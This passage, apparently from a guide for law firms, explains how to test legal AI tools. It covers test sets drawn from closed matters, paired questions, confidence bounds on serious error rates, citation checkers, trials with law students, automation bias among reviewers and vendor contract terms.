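| Clumsy wording | Minor | Read the answer |

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch in daily use because nothing in the answer points to what is missing. Williams notes that a reviewer can find a missing authority only by redoing the work. In a test, the firm already knows what the answer should contain, so it can count omissions.

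### Build the test from closed matters

Closed files make good test material because the firm knows how each matter ended. Lawyers should draw them at random from recent years rather than from memory, since the files they remember tend to be unusual. They should also leave in defects such as bad scans and vague client emails. Williams warns that results on clean text don't carry over to a 500-page scanned record.

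One lawyer writes the criteria for each task and marks the essential ones. A second lawyer checks them, because the firm's original advice may have been wrong or incomplete. The graders shouldn't know which system wrote an answer. If the firm uses an LLM judge to save time, lawyers should first test it on answers with known errors.

A firm also needs to protect client files during the test. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) warns that case details sent to a commercial model may fall outside attorney-client privilege. The firm should agree on confidentiality terms with the vendor before uploading anything, or run the test entirely on its own computers.

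The same paper describes a test of this kind. Experienced defenders from New Jersey's public defender office gave NotebookLM, a retrieval tool from Google, a small set of relevant briefs and put 100 queries to it. They found problems in 66% of the answers, including invented material, missing content and poor handling of legal context. With a sample of this size, the true rate is probably between 56% and 75%. That range is precise enough to reject a tool for unsupervised use, but a firm would need to test many more queries to show that serious errors are rare.

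### Add pairs with different answers

Some tasks should come in pairs that differ in one detail but need different answers, like the "must" and "may" sentences in LexFlip. In the earlier deposit example, the landlord had until 19 April, so the landlord is late if the tenant asks on 25 April but not if the tenant asks on 5 April. Other pairs can change the state, the year of the events or a word in the contract.

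A pair should count as correct only if both answers are right. A system that always replies "not late" would get half of these questions right but none of the pairs. GPT-4.1, which got every Wyoming version of the car crash case wrong, would have scored zero on pairs that differed only in the court. The set should also include pairs that are worded differently but have the same answer, to catch a system that changes its answer whenever the text changes.

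A firm's test needs a separate group of questions on recently amended law. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave 60 Indian contract-law problems to ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI. On 20 questions about forming a contract, the systems scored between 80% and 100%. Another ten questions were mainly about court orders to carry out a contract, which a 2018 Indian statute made easier to obtain. ChatGPT got seven of these right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. Ten questions are too few to rank the systems, but enough for a firm to see where to test further.

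John and colleagues also asked each system to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave 19 wrong answers that it rated 9 or 10, Perplexity gave nine and ChatGPT four. The prompt required a definite verdict, which may have raised the ratings. Even so, a firm shouldn't use a model's stated confidence to decide which answers to check.

### Repeat each task and count serious errors separately

Because wording can change a model's answer, the firm should run each task several times, keeping the wording the same in some runs and changing it in others. It should count a task as failed if any run contains a serious error. Five runs of 300 tasks count as 300 tasks, not 1,500, because repeated runs of a task share the same facts and law.

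A firm should count serious errors separately. A system that meets 97% of the criteria but gets three deadlines wrong is more dangerous than one that meets 92% and fails only on wording, even though it has the higher average score.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a system makes a serious error on a share *p* of tasks, and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* tasks without one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

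$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the test finds two errors in 300 tasks, the firm adds the chances of zero, one and two errors and solves for the *p* at which they total 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} + 300\,p\,(1-p)^{299} + 44{,}850\,p^2(1-p)^{298} = 0.05$$

| Tasks | Serious errors found | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0% | 5.8% |
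| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |

A system that makes a serious error in one of every 17 or 18 tasks could therefore still complete a 50-task test without one. Even at the 1% bound, a system given 2,000 such tasks a year could make 20 serious errors. A more cautious firm can ask for 99% confidence, which raises the bound to 1.5% for a test of 300 tasks with no serious errors. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends the same flexibility in choosing a confidence level for small medical trials that observe no adverse events.

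Good systems will often fail a test that allows no errors. A system that makes a serious error in one task out of 200 has only a 22% chance of completing 300 tasks without a serious error. The firm should decide beforehand how high a bound on the error rate it will accept. If it keeps repeating the test until a system passes, the bound no longer holds.

The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the firm takes 300 questions from 30 matters, and a system that misreads a file gets every question about it wrong, the test gives only about as much information as 30 independent tasks. The upper bound is then 9.5%.

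Graders can also miss errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before accepting that it found none. If the firm's graders notice only half of the serious errors, finding none in 300 tasks supports an upper bound of about 2% on the serious error rate, not 1%.

A system's error rate on a test helps a firm decide how much checking to require for a type of work, as long as new tasks resemble those in the test. Williams argues that a judgment about one generated document doesn't carry over to another. That is true of individual memos, because a lawyer can't tell from a low error rate whether a particular memo is correct.

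### Retest after every update

Vendors change their models often, and Williams notes that performance can shift even when a model's name stays the same. The law also changes, so an unchanged system can start to give outdated answers. A firm should repeat the test after each model update and revise the criteria when the law changes.

The firm should run the old and new versions on the same tasks so that it can look at the ones only one version failed. If the new version fails five tasks that the old one passed, and passes none that the old one failed, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the two versions were equally good, all five differences would be failures by the new one only about 3% of the time. Two new failures would be weaker evidence, but lawyers should still read them, since both might involve the same missed rule.

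The firm should set aside some tasks for these comparisons and not use them when adjusting prompts. Once staff have changed their prompts to fix failures on particular tasks, a good score on those tasks no longer shows how the system will do on new ones.

### A brief with 40 citations

A firm can use similar arithmetic to decide how to use an automatic citation checker. Suppose a brief has 40 pinpoint citations, and the cited pages don't support two of them. The checker has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 13%, close to what GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning achieved on wrong pages in court opinions. On average, it would sort the citations like this:

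| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Sound | 4.9 | 33.1 | 38 |
| Total | 6.1 | 33.9 | 40 |

The checker flags about one real error and five sound citations, and it misses about one other error. If it catches each error independently, the chance that it catches both is 36% (0.6 × 0.6), so a lawyer who reads only the flagged citations will leave at least one bad citation in the brief 64% of the time.

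The checker is still better than a small spot check. A lawyer who reads ten of the 40 cited pages at random would miss both errors 56% of the time. The checker would miss both 16% of the time, and the lawyer would have only about six pages to read.

Results also depend on the type of document. On citations from real briefs, Verma measured a recall of 82.0% and a false positive rate of 14.4% for the same model. At that recall, the chance of missing at least one of the two errors falls to 33%, which is still too high for a lawyer to skip reviewing the citations the checker passed.

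If each page takes six minutes to read, all 40 take four hours and the six flagged ones take 36 minutes. A sensible compromise is to run a text search for every quotation and then have a lawyer open every authority the argument depends on, flagged or not. The lawyer can use the flags to choose which pages to read first, but should read the page itself rather than the checker's explanation, which may describe words that aren't on the page.

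A citation may also go unflagged because the checker never examined it. Liu and colleagues found that their GPT-5 agent ran out of steps on 29.5% of the short test excerpts. The longest brief they collected had more than 1,000 citations. A checker should therefore mark every citation as supported, unsupported or not checked.

Lawyers should check the other side's citations too. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, which Verma describes, a California appeals court declined to award sanctions to opposing counsel, partly because counsel hadn't told the court about the fabricated citations.

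### Trials of lawyers' work with AI

A firm also needs to know what happens when people work with the system. Most controlled trials have used law students, who are cheaper to recruit than lawyers but have less experience spotting errors.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Newer tools did better in a trial reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026). Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a legal tool that searches for sources. Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine, reports that students did better work with AI on four of the six tasks. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of them.

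An earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that o1-preview led to some hallucinations, while students who used Vincent produced about as many as students without AI. *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release from Vincent's maker, vLex, claims that the tool produced fewer hallucinations than the students did. A buyer should read the study behind such a claim.

The stage at which people use AI also matters. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a 2026 trial in which about 100 students combined legal sources, applied them to a client's problem and then revised a memo. AI improved students' work on the first task by 50% to 70%, and the students who had used it also did better on the second task, which everyone did without AI. But when everyone used AI to revise their memos, weak drafts often improved and strong ones sometimes got worse. A firm that uses AI to polish finished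 work should compare the revision with the original and check every substantive change.

### A trial of checking

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check documents with AI. The researchers worked with the Los Angeles trial court on debt cases in which the defendant never responded, so only the court would notice a flaw in the creditor's papers. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to build an assistant that checked whether a case met seven legal requirements and linked each recommendation to passages in the file.

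After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The team randomly chose which students had the assistant.

| | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy across the seven requirements | 88% | 93% | 94% |
| Cases rejected, of 11 with the most serious defects | 8 | – | 9 |
| Excessive claims caught, of 18 | 11 | – | 17 |

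Students with the assistant also spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students without it had avoided. On average, they were only about one percentage point more accurate than the assistant alone, a difference that may be due to chance.

These results come from a task that suits AI well. The evidence was in files averaging 55 pages, and reviewers had a checklist and links to the relevant passages. By contrast, a reviewer of a research memo may have to look for a case that the system never mentioned.

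Links to the source may help more than summaries. Worledge and colleagues describe an experiment by Nielsen and others in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

### Why reviewers miss errors

People tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when other information contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on a labelling task. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. The task wasn't legal, but checking an AI's answer also takes lawyers extra effort when they have to open a case and read it.

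Reviewers may also become less careful over time. LSJ's *The siren's song of GenAI* reports on a University of Wollongong study of "verification drift", in which users start out cautious but come to trust a system because its answers are polished. Encountering errors may have the opposite effect. In a survey of 380 Indian law students by John and colleagues, those who had repeatedly encountered fabricated citations rated how often they checked at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had encountered none. These ratings are self-reported, and students who check more may simply find more fabrications.

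Scientific American reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found that feedback and cash rewards both made people less likely to follow faulty AI, but neither solved the problem.

A firm can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in practice drafts, which must never reach a client. Suppose a system makes a serious error in 2% of drafts. If reviewers catch 80% of these errors, four bad drafts in every 1,000 get through. If they catch only 50%, ten get through, even though the system is no worse.

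The firm should also measure how long its lawyers take to check and correct the system's drafts. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that human lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task, while AI tools took seconds. If a lawyer then needs ten minutes to check a draft and five to fix it, the AI has saved no time. Of 72 lawyers surveyed for the study, 35% said easier verification would do most to increase their use of AI, while 21% chose better accuracy.

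### Policies, vendor tests and contracts

Less evidence supports firms' own controls than supports the tools. In one recent survey that Williams cites, nearly half of law firm respondents had no AI policy and most had received no training. In another survey, from 2026, 83% of in-house legal leaders couldn't measure whether their spending on AI was working.

A written policy may not change what lawyers do. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, the firm required independent verification of AI output, but a lawyer filed documents containing hallucinations. Williams points out that the policy didn't specify how much checking to do for the tool and the task.

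| Practice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Linking AI findings to passages in the file | Trials found faster review, and one also found fewer errors |
| Using a legal tool with search to draft | A trial found better work and about as many hallucinations as without AI |
| Giving a citation checker stricter instructions | Tests found more errors caught but also more false alarms |
| Rewarding people for catching AI errors | An experiment outside law found some benefit |
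| Written policies, general training and signed checklists | Widely recommended, with little evidence that they reduce errors |
| Private test sets, logs and contract terms | Recommended here because they help a firm find errors, not because trials have shown that they reduce them |

Some firms and vendors run tests. The London-based firm Ashurst measured time saved, accuracy and quality in a trial with its own lawyers and published the results. Bloomberg Law's *Gen AI Cut Lawyers’ Drafting Time in Half, UK’s Ashurst Says* reports that the firm designed its own method because it knew of no other firm that had done so.

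Thomson Reuters automatically scores every test run of CoCounsel to find anything that has got worse, according to Alexander. Attorneys also rate its output for correctness, completeness, readability and fitness for professional use. The company distinguishes between a passage that partly supports a claim and a passage cited when the real support is in a different authority. These methods are sensible, but the company's published evaluation covered only 50 tasks. Even if attorneys had found no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate would have been 5.8%.

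Williams explains that when New York's court system approves an AI tool for its staff, the approval means the technology is safe to use, not that it suits a particular legal task. A vendor's security certificate likewise doesn't show that a tool is accurate or suited to the task.

To help a firm find out what went wrong, logs should record the prompt, the model version, the sources retrieved, the output and the reviewer's changes. New York's courts keep the prompts of judges and staff as official records open to audit and disclosure. A firm should assume that someone may ask for its logs too, although at least one New York court has given a litigant's prompts conditional protection as trial preparation material.

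A firm can ask for several of these things in its contract with the vendor:

- notice before a model changes, and enough time with the old version to compare the two
- complete logs that the firm can export and keep
- permission to test the product and share the results
- a ban on training models with client files
- a clear statement of who pays if the system's error harms a client.

It should also ask its professional liability insurer in writing whether the policy covers such errors and what records a claim would require.

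Small firms will struggle to do all this. The DeCE study estimates that a legal expert needs 45 minutes to grade each answer, so grading 300 answers would take 225 hours. Williams therefore argues for shared benchmarks and simple software that lets each organisation run standard tests on its own files. Liu and colleagues suggest that public agencies use their citation benchmark to audit products before buying them. Small firms could do the same, or pool their closed matters through a bar association after removing client details.
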